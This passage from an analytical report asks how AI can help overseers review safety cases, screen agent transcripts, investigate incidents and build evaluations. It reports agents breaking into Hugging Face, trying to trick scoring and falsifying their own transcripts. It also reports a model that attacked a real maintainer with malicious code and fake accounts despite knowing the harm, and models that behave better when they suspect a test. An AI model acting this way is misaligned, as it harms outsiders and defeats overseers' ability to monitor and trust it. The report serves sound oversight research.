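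The researchers tried three styles of prompt and ran everything five times, which produced 960 reviews. One researcher rated each review from 1 (best) to 5 on how informative, coherent and useful it was. The table shows the average ratings for the best style, a prompt with step-by-step instructions and one worked example.

| Criterion, from easiest to hardest | DeepSeek-R1, all three ratings | Four models, all three ratings | Four models, usefulness only |
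|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension: does the evidence connect to the claims? | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Well-formedness: is the structure free of errors? | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Expressive sufficiency: is the argument complete and clear? | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Criticism and defeat: is the argument convincing? | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The models did best on structure, but their scores didn't consistently fall as the criteria got harder. They made mistakes even on structure. In the safety case for a drug pump, two goals shared the label G3, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence when only one did.

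The models did worst on expressive sufficiency, largely because the cases referred to outside documents that the researchers didn't have and couldn't provide. As a result, they flagged valid references as problems. A newer model would have the same difficulty without those documents.

In other respects the results are out of date, because all four models are several generations old and current ones would probably do much better. The assurance cases were also small. The largest had 76 elements, while Yu and colleagues note that a safety case for air traffic control can run to over 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The researchers also had no list of the real flaws in each case, so we can't tell from the ratings how many the models missed.

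I think the effect of the prompts is more likely to last. Instructions and an example improved each model's average by 0.8 to 1.1 points over a bare request, while the best and worst models given the same instructions differed by only 0.6. An office might therefore gain more from a specialist spending a week writing down how she reviews a document than from switching to a slightly better model.

The models also graded the assurance cases. Their average grades were similar, but they agreed on individual cases about as often as they would by chance. At least for these models, an overall grade was a poor substitute for having an expert weigh the evidence.

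A better test would be to plant known flaws in realistic safety cases, then count how many a current model finds and how many false alarms it raises. False alarms matter because a specialist may have to read each one.

The UK government has tested AI on easier documents, using its Consult tool to sort responses to public consultations into themes. In 2025 the government reported that Consult had analysed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and that its results nearly matched those of officials. Later that year the tool sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

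Even with the checks, the tool saves a great deal of labor. An important theme in a consultation appears in hundreds of responses, so misfiling a few hardly matters. But the most important point in a safety report may be in a single sentence in an appendix, so one mistake could mean missing it.

### Auditing what the AI discards

An office that lets AI choose which pages people read needs to know what it is missing. Suppose the AI discards 10,000 pages as irrelevant, and a reviewer reads a random sample of 300 and finds nothing relevant. The office still has to estimate how many relevant pages could be among the other 9,700.

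Each discarded page has a 97% chance of staying out of the sample. If the pile contains 98 relevant pages, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 0.97⁹⁸, or 5%. Since the reviewer found none, she can say with 95% confidence that the AI wrongly discarded no more than about 100 pages, or 1% of the pile. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the size of a sample that contains no errors. Here, 3 ÷ 300 is 1%. If she had found one relevant page, the limit would have risen to roughly 155 pages.

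Whether 100 missed pages is a lot depends on how many relevant pages the AI kept. If it kept 400, it found at least 80% of them. If it kept only 50, it may have missed two thirds of them.

At three minutes a page, the reviewer can read the 300-page sample in 15 hours, compared with 500 for the whole pile. A stricter audit that brings the limit down to 10 pages would require her to read about 2,600 pages, which takes 130 hours. To be 95% sure that no relevant pages remained, she would have to read 9,500. If the pile contains just one crucial page, the 300-page sample has only a 3% chance of including it.

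Sampling is thus a good way to audit an AI that sorts copyright policies, where the same kind of information recurs, but it is not a reliable way to check that the AI hasn't discarded the only alarming test result. For the parts of a file that could contain such a result, an office would do better to have a person, or at least several different AI models, read everything. METR recommends using more than one model for important reviews at Anthropic, ideally with people checking the verdicts, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a single system's blind spot. The office can also mix in pages it knows are relevant and see whether the AI keeps them.

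The audit works only if the person reading the sample can recognise a relevant page. A generalist can do this if the AI is searching for missing forms, but a specialist has to spend the 15 hours if it is searching for signs that a test was too easy. In the earlier example of a small review team, AI stopped being worthwhile once experts had to spend 18 hours checking its output, so even this modest audit would use up most of the benefit.

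## Can AI monitor models and investigate incidents for an overseer?

Monitoring involves far more text than document review. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own, and its transcript is the record of what it reasoned, wrote and did. A large developer accumulates hundreds of millions of transcripts, and one that shows dangerous behavior can look much like the rest until somebody reads it closely.

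Finding and acting on dangerous model behavior takes five steps. An overseer has to collect transcripts, screen them for signs of trouble, rank the flagged ones, interpret the most worrying, and escalate cases to someone who can stop the model or open an investigation. Anthropic had to do much of this in the summer of 2026, when it searched its records for tests in which its models had broken into real computer systems.

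In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, according to figures that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the review missed a separate batch of transcripts. Apparently for that reason, a fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed until August. A more accurate detector would not have helped, because the July review had not collected that batch.

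Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, the total given in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed those, and Anthropic reports that it found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

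A person who spent one minute on each of 9.2 million transcripts would need about 90 working years to finish. Engineers can write down the signs they are looking for and check a sample of the results, so screening meets both conditions for counting as labor. Ranking needs an expert to decide what counts as serious, but an AI can then apply the expert's written scale to every case.

Interpreting the incidents was harder, and Anthropic's account of them changed. The test instructions had described a simulation without internet access, and in July Anthropic emphasised that a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it also blamed the model's "motivated reasoning" and willingness to take harmful actions. The distinction matters because a company can fix a misconfiguration quickly, but a model that reasons its way into harmful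 actions may need retraining.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble with a single incident. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. AISI couldn't yet say when the model had understood that its actions were real, and called its analysis so far "a mixed picture". It published a further investigation of the model's reasons on 23 October, 80 days after the first report. Adding ten careful readers would probably not have shortened that wait much.

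AI agents have been weakest at roughly this kind of work. METR (2026) studied the agents that AI companies were using internally early that year and found that they could complete weeks of expert work when progress was easy to verify, but did significantly worse at strategic judgment and at modelling an adversary. Newer agents are probably better at both, but an overseer still has no easy way to verify a claim about why a model did something.

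### Ten thousand alerts

Even screening can use up an office's time if the detector raises too many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000,000 transcripts are serious cases, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will catch 95 real cases and raise 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of those roughly 10,100 alerts are real, even though the detector classifies 99% of all transcripts correctly, because harmless transcripts outnumber serious ones by almost 10,000 to 1.

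The table assumes that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert. In the last row, a second AI checks the alerts from the first and passes on 95% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones.

| Detector | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | about 1,700 hours |
| 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | about 180 hours |
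| 1% false alarms, then a second AI check | 90 | 500 | 15% | about 100 hours |

With a 1% false-alarm rate, one reviewer would spend a full working year on the detector's alerts. Cutting the rate to 0.1% reduces that to about five weeks. Catching all 100 serious cases instead of 95 would add only 50 minutes of reading. An office short of reviewer time should therefore focus mostly on reducing false alarms, unless its main worry is disasters, in which case missed cases matter more.

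The second check saves the most time, but it raises missed cases from 5 to 10. It works this well only if the second AI makes different mistakes from the first, and a copy of the same model would probably make the same ones.

Real cases may be rarer than in this example. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about 43 per million. At that rate, only one alert in 250 from the 1% detector would be real.

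A reviewer may be able to dismiss a false alarm in ten minutes, but a real case takes longer to investigate. If a specialist needs 20 hours to work out what happened in each of the 95 real cases, those investigations add 1,900 hours, whichever detector the office uses. Cutting false alarms by nine tenths would then reduce the total work by only about 40%, from about 3,600 hours to 2,100.

Some of the 95 cases would belong to the same incident, as Anthropic's six runs belonged to three incidents. Software can group cases that share an account, a server or a time, so that the specialist investigates each incident once. Unlike faster screening, this saves expert hours.

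### What OpenAI did with its warnings

An accurate alert helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and agents accessing the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the responders traced it to agents using such a board in a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI shut the server down and fixed the weakness, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand what the messages between agents meant. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within days.

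So OpenAI had collected the evidence, and its tools had flagged some of it. The failure was in interpreting and escalating that evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but on 27 June the responders had already received an alert and found a message board. A second change seems more important. OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, so they no longer have to be sure that something is wrong before they stop a test.

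This rule replaces some judgment with a default that anyone on call can follow. It also means that any false alarm staff can't rule out in time interrupts legitimate work. With 10,000 alerts for every 95 real cases, people would soon look for ways around the rule. OpenAI pages staff around the clock only for the most severe alerts.

A government overseer usually learns of such events much later, since it doesn't see the transcripts as agents produce them. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the EU's intermittent oversight doesn't give regulators the tools to monitor agents and intervene. American states also had to investigate from outside the company. In late August, about a month after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

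### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The most detailed public account of how AI can help outsiders investigate comes from the same incident. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, examine how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

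About 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The investigators received roughly 1,300 transcripts, many several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would contain about a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or nearly 40 working years, to read them all.

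The three investigators therefore gave most of the reading to "analysis agents" running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often directed large teams of other agents. In twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, the model searched for specific kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. It listed the most relevant entries in each stretch of text, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, followed up in the transcripts and wrote a summary for the investigators.

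Wijk and colleagues estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided as free credits. The same money would pay three to seven people for a year at the salaries the EU AI Office offered in 2025, and they could read less than a fifth of the material in that time.

The human investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with passages from many transcripts. The analysis agents had picked out most of those passages, but the investigators chose some at random and read others that OpenAI's researchers suggested. They spoke with nine of those researchers in some depth. They also spot-checked the agents' work, for instance by asking OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The reconstructed times were correct to within a few minutes.

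One of their most valuable checks was whether they had the right transcripts. By the second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They randomly sampled messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

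OpenAI then ran a simpler, more transparent search and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the analysis agents traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and found the probable source of six more. The investigators also learned from the fuller set that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which an earlier sweep for deception had missed. The AI did nearly all the tracing, but people had to suspect that the evidence was incomplete and find a way to measure how much was missing.

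The work also changed the explanation of the attack. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described the agents' goal as stealing the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not remove the agents' main motive.

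The analysis agents made many mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten hits, of which three to six were real. Wijk and colleagues expect other errors remain and believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors they found.

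The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and didn't put the most important findings first. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the results. A few more days would have helped only if people who understood the material had spent them reading. AI had removed most of the labor, and the investigation was then limited by how much three experts could understand and judge.

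Even so, Wijk and colleagues write that an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available, which seems clearly right. Without it, three people could have read a few dozen excerpts and interviewed the staff, but they would have had little idea how much they were missing.

### Using the investigated company's model

GPT-5.6 Sol was not a neutral reader of the transcripts, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Nearly all the rest ran on an internal OpenAI research model. Wijk and colleagues also found that their analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

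In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second analysis agent review the case. It suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change, even though their approval didn't make it any less malicious.

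Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either analysis agent had lied or deliberately played down the deception. But they can't rule out that the model misled them elsewhere, and they aren't confident they would have noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to do the same.

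This affects some of their conclusions more than others. A computer can count messages, and people can check the count. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is much less certain, because a reader who describes deception too mildly would produce that result. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, which supports the finding a little, but they weren't independent of the company either.

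OpenAI also controlled the conditions of the work. It raised the investigators' limit on model use from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and turned off filters that had blocked analysis of cybersecurity material. It set the dates to be examined, agreed on the seven questions in advance and could redact non-public information. The investigators say that OpenAI was forthcoming and that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their findings.

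A company facing a fine would have much less reason to be so helpful. An overseer that expects a dispute needs its own computing budget and a model the company doesn't control. It could use a rival developer's model, but the investigated company may object to sending its secrets to a competitor. The overseer could instead run an openly available model on its own machines, which keeps the transcripts private but may mean using a less capable model.

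Using another company's model doesn't guarantee neutral summaries. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during tests, so their models might also describe such conduct too mildly. An office can test for this by planting episodes that experts have already judged deceptive and checking how bluntly each model describes them. If a conclusion could lead to a fine or a recall, a person should read the original passage as well as the summary.

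Even a perfect reader would have left some questions unanswered. Wijk and colleagues weren't allowed to examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, and they couldn't run the internal model because OpenAI had closed off access to it. In July, METR had proposed that independent investigators should be able to run every model involved and search the training data. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that such a full investigation could take weeks or months. It had already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, so someone would have to choose which ones to investigate fully.

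### Complaints and incident notices

Government overseers depend heavily on what others report. The EU AI Office receives incident notices from developers. It also receives complaints and whistleblower reports, which the European Commission promises to keep confidential (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

AI can translate such reports, remove duplicates, pick out names and dates, and send each report to the right team. It already does some public sorting. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, pairs an AI-written summary with a reason for classing the event as an incident. The entry is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role, so it helped people find and compare a known incident but gave no early warning.

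When there are few enough reports for people to read them all, AI should decide the reading order, but people should still read every one. Suppose the Office receives 2,000 reports a year, ten of them serious, and a person needs 15 minutes to read each report. Reading them all takes 500 hours, less than a third of one person's year. Letting an AI close the 1,600 it ranked lowest would save 400 hours. But if one of those was an engineer's two-line note that a test had carried on after an alarm, the Office could lose its only chance to step in early.

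That calculation changes if the Office receives 200,000 reports, many of them drafted by AI. It would then have to rely on screening, but a person could still read every whistleblower report, since there are likely to be few of those. To keep the promise of confidentiality, the Office also shouldn't send a whistleblower's account of a company to a model running on that company's servers.

AI may help most by linking reports. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and Hugging Face's records of the attack included the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had held part of the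 evidence for days without knowing what the other had.

With detailed notices from both companies, an overseer could have used software to compare the credentials, server names and dates within minutes. A specialist would still have had to rule out a coincidence, but she would have known where to look. This requires the overseer to receive both notices, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the hacking. If they don't, the AI Office would have to hear about the next such attack from the victim or a whistleblower.

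## Can AI design the tests, or only build and run them?

An incident shows what a model has already done, but to learn what it might do next, overseers have to test it, and someone has to design the tests.

AISI, the UK institute, designed a test after its July incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during a cybersecurity exercise. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes how AISI built the test and what happened when it was tried on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. In a supply-chain attack, someone slips malicious code into software that other people install. The table follows the test from the first decision to the last.

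| Step | What AISI's researchers did | Who can do this now |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the property | Asked whether a model stuck on a cybersecurity task would attack outsiders | Experts |
| Define the evidence | Set out five stages, from researching an outsider to delivering malicious code | Experts |
| Write the tasks | Had a model write 100 scenarios from detailed guidance | AI |
| Build the environment | Had a model invent the replies of servers and websites | AI, after experts correct its mistakes |
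| Draw out the model's full ability | Turned off safeguards and set reasoning effort to the maximum | Software for the settings, experts to decide whether they are enough |
| Run the test | Ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns | AI |
| Grade the results | Had AI judges apply instructions that researchers had refined | AI, with people checking a sample |
| Interpret the results | Asked whether the model would behave the same way outside a simulation | Experts |

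AI already does most of the writing, running and grading of tests, so an office can produce a large test quickly, but that test may still measure the wrong thing.

### How Petri runs a test

The researchers ran their scenarios on Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Petri uses three AI models. The *target* is the model under test, the *auditor* simulates everyone and everything the target deals with, and the *judge* grades the transcript.

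The researchers first wrote guidance for the model that would invent the scenarios. They explained which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour and what tools and networks a realistic exercise would contain. Much of the expert judgment went into this guidance, which drew on real incidents. In most scenarios, the target starts with a summary of many hours of failed attempts, so nobody has to run those attempts.

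The target then works on its task as usual. If it requests a list of files from a server, the auditor makes up a plausible reply, because the server doesn't exist. When the target detects a mistake in the simulation, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try again. The auditor was usually Claude Opus 5.

Early versions weren't realistic enough. The auditor made errors in hashes (digital fingerprints that a target can check), so the researchers gave it a tool to compute them. They also told it which mistakes it tended to make and gave it more turns to fix them. An AI could have made these changes, but the researchers first had to decide that the flaws might be affecting the results.

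People also checked the AI judges, though Souly and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed. Anthropic did report agreement for Bloom, a similar tool from December 2025 that writes, runs and grades scenarios from a description of a behaviour. On 40 transcripts that people had scored, the best AI judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The second-best judge's correlation was 0.75. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing models, but a judge can rank transcripts correctly and still score them all too leniently.

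AI judges that agree with human graders on old models may also not agree with them on new ones. GPT-6 Astra reasoned so differently from its predecessors that AISI's tools sometimes missed its statements that the environment was simulated. The researchers had to develop a better method, which included grading each message separately. An office that relies on AI judges should check them against human graders again for every new model.

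### ExploitGym's impossible tasks

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) builds its 898 tasks from real flaws. Of these, 520 tasks involve ordinary programs, 185 involve the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and 193 involve the core of the Linux operating system.

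In each task, the agent gets the program and an input that triggers the flaw. It must retrieve a secret string, called a flag, that it can reach only by running code without permission. An AI judge then reads the transcript and rejects the solution if the agent took a shortcut, such as using an easier flaw.

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the break-in, estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. Automated tools found many of the flaws by feeding programs unusual input until something went wrong, which could explain the problem. A crash proves that a flaw exists, but an attacker may be unable to do anything with it except crash the program again.

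For the browser tasks, Wang and colleagues confirmed that each input triggered its flaw and kept 185 of 403 candidates. This check doesn't show whether a flaw is useful. That is less of a concern for the Linux tasks taken from a Google hacking competition, because they come with a working attack.

Impossible tasks lower the scores. Claude Mythos Preview did best, solving 157 tasks (17%) within a two-hour limit. If 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible, it solved 25 to 29% of the possible ones. Impossible tasks also encourage cheating, since an agent can't succeed at them any other way. AISI has found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability, so designers should expect it.

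Three checks could have caught the problem:

- **Require a working solution for every task.** AI could do most of this, by running several strong agents for days and keeping every task that any of them solves. But the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested had only 369 successes between them, so none of them solved at least 529 of the tasks. Dropping all of those would also remove the hard but possible tasks, which the benchmark needs to measure stronger models. A security expert would have to help sort them.
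- **Examine a random sample.** If 30% of tasks are impossible, a sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one. AI could draft an explanation of why each task looks possible or impossible, and an expert could check it. At a day per task, this would take two weeks. Sampling works here because the defect is so common.
- **Try the test with tasks known to be impossible.** AI could run these in a sealed environment and report what agents do when they get stuck.

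So AI could have run much of each check. The expert's main contribution would have been to ask, before anyone used the scores, whether the tasks were solvable.

### Testing at full strength

An agent may also fail a task because it had too little time. Mythos Preview's failed attempts at ExploitGym averaged about 112 minutes, so most probably ran into the two-hour limit. AISI reports that raising the limit on an agent's compute changes its measured capability and even how fast the best models seem to be improving. Rerunning a test with more time and compute is labor that software can do overnight.

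Some failures take a more suspicious reader to notice. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks in ExploitGym, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 also spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. The newer model is unlikely to be half as capable, so an experienced tester would wonder whether it was refusing or giving up early. An AI could then search the transcripts for refusals. If it found none, someone would have to decide whether better instructions might still help the model solve more tasks, and when to stop trying.

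Testing models at full strength can also be dangerous. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave models open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. Mythos 5 attacked real people under those conditions. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This makes the tests safer, but AISI now has to judge whether a model would do as well with real websites as it does with imitations.

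### Replaying the July incident

Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of AISI's 43 test runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its notes, it called the people involved "personas", so it might have mistaken them for characters in the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the attack was an honest mistake. If it was, better information should have stopped it.

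Long-running agents periodically replace their full history with a summary and continue from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications. They then let the model continue from the edited summary in a simulation without internet access. Because they changed only the summary, they could see how the model's behaviour depended on what it knew.

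Some clarifications removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. In others, it was told that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not a permitted target, or that the attack wouldn't help it reach the flag. The table shows the main variants.

| Variant | Question behind it | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 clarifications | How much evidence does it take to stop the attack? | Kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 |
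| Direct questions about the maintainer and the rules | Does the model understand the evidence? | Mostly said the attack was harmful and out of scope after about 4 clarifications |
| 16 clarifications and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Does an explicit ban work where facts don't? | Attacked in 3 of 25 runs |
| A question after every turn | Do its answers change as the attack goes on? | Said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated |
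| An instruction to investigate the maintainer | Does looking for evidence correct the mistake? | Never concluded that the maintainer was real |

An honest mistake is a poor explanation here, because Mythos 5 could state that the attack would harm a real person, yet attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that it was probably reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task.

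They also considered a more charitable reading of the fourth variant, that the model had found new evidence of a simulation as it went along. They had Claude Opus 5 assess what Mythos 5 had seen in each of 25 runs. The evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only one.

The results still depend on some debatable choices. The edited summary kept the attack among its suggested next steps, which contradicted its "DO NOT ATTACK" section. Developers would also normally put such a ban in the instructions, not a summary. I therefore put more weight on the gap between the model's answers and its actions than on the 3 runs in 25.

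Even that gap depends on which question the researchers ask. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap. Asking both questions is easy, but somebody has to decide which answer shows that a model understood what it was doing.

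AI did much of the work once the researchers had made such decisions. For example, they listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Claude Opus 5 then looked for these arguments in the models' answers. The investigation, which included a wider test on 100 scenarios, involved more than 5,500 simulated runs, far more than the six researchers could have read closely.

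### When the model recognises a test

The wider test compared eight models. The table shows how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and why the result is hard to interpret.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Seldom mentioned that this might be an alignment test |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Said in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated |
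| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Ran out of memory for text in 153 of 200 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Said in 24% of runs that results were fabricated |
| Opus 5 | 1% | More aware of being tested than Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | More aware of being tested than Mythos 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | More aware of being tested than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Mostly held back because of practical obstacles |

The two scores of zero could easily mislead an official who saw nothing else. GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, but it may have behaved well because it suspected that someone was checking. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement in Anthropic's newer models is real. METR had a similar doubt about Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6.

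A test meant to measure whether a model respects limits may partly measure whether it can spot a test, which is a problem of construct validity. AI can count how often a model mentions that it suspects a test, but the count may be too low. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers later asked what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. It may have had suspicions it never wrote down, or the question may have given it the idea.

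A model's claim that its surroundings are fake isn't reliable either. GPT-6 Astra once called a hash synthetic after miscounting its 64 characters as 63. OpenAI found that models claimed to be in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, even though they were doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says that nothing is real.

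Making the simulation more convincing should help, but it's hard to remove every clue. When AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in one of its restricted test environments, the agent identified the institute by name despite the initial countermeasures.

### Searching through thousands of tests

If AI can write test scenarios for almost nothing, people may not need much insight into which ones to write. An office could generate 10,000, run them all and keep the best.

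This works well for finding failures. AISI's researchers did this on a small scale when they picked the ten scenarios, out of 100, that most often led GPT-6 Astra out of bounds. They then added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The most severe attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. They needed scenarios where attacks were common to have a good chance of seeing a drop.

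The same ten scenarios would badly overestimate how often the model attacks in general, so Souly and colleagues also used the other 90. Some of the overestimate would come from chance. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in each of 1,000 scenarios, and an office runs each scenario five times. About nine scenarios will show misbehaviour in at least three of the five runs. Running those nine again would show that their high rates were due to chance.

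More runs won't fix a scenario that nudges the model towards an attack or looks obviously fake. A search that rewards misbehaviour will tend to pick such scenarios because they produce so much of it. AISI has said that a key next step is finding better ways to search for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic. An AI judge can score realism, but people have to check whether its score accurately measures it.

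An office could instead keep the tests that separate models already known to differ. Anthropic tried this with the tool Bloom by giving models ten deliberately odd behaviours, and Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one for nine of the ten. This is a useful minimum standard, but a planted behaviour is probably easier to detect than one that a model developed in training and shows only under pressure.

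The best standard for a test would be whether it predicts what models do in real use. Anthropic describes this as difficult, and searching through many candidate tests makes it harder to tell predictive tests from lucky ones. Suppose an office knows which of five models later misbehaved, and keeps every test that would have predicted all five outcomes correctly. A test no better than a coin flip has a 1 in 32 chance of passing, so about 310 out of 10,000 such tests would pass. The office would need at least 14 models to expect fewer than one of them to pass.

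Overseers have few well-documented incidents to check their tests against, and the models change every few months, so for now they have to rely partly on an expert's reasons for thinking that a test resembles the real situation. An office with two such experts should probably let AI write the scenarios and have the experts spend their time deciding which to throw out.

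## Can AI help judge which threats are serious?

Threat assessors draw on test results, incident reports and many other sources. They work from threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. For biological weapons, they list the ways an AI model could help someone cause an outbreak and gather evidence on each. They then estimate how likely and severe each is, and decide whether the danger has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards.

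Listing possible threats and gathering information about them are mostly labor. An assessor could combine five kinds of attacker, six kinds of harm and eight stages of preparation into 240 possible pathways. A person who spent half an hour describing each pathway would need 120 hours, while AI could draft all the descriptions in an afternoon. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, outside experts describe the model as very strong at choosing scenarios and very reliable at reviewing scientific literature.

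However, a long list can still be narrow. The experts also found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design no matter how they prompted it. An office that relied on one model might get 240 variations on a few ideas, so it still needs people, or at least several different models, to look for what is missing.

Extra labor helps less with estimating how serious threats are than with listing them. If two biologists each spend two hours assessing every threat pathway, 240 pathways take 960 expert hours, and an AI that doubles the list doubles that work. More reading may not improve the estimates, because even the largest published study of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory leaves the question open.

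### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The researchers assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

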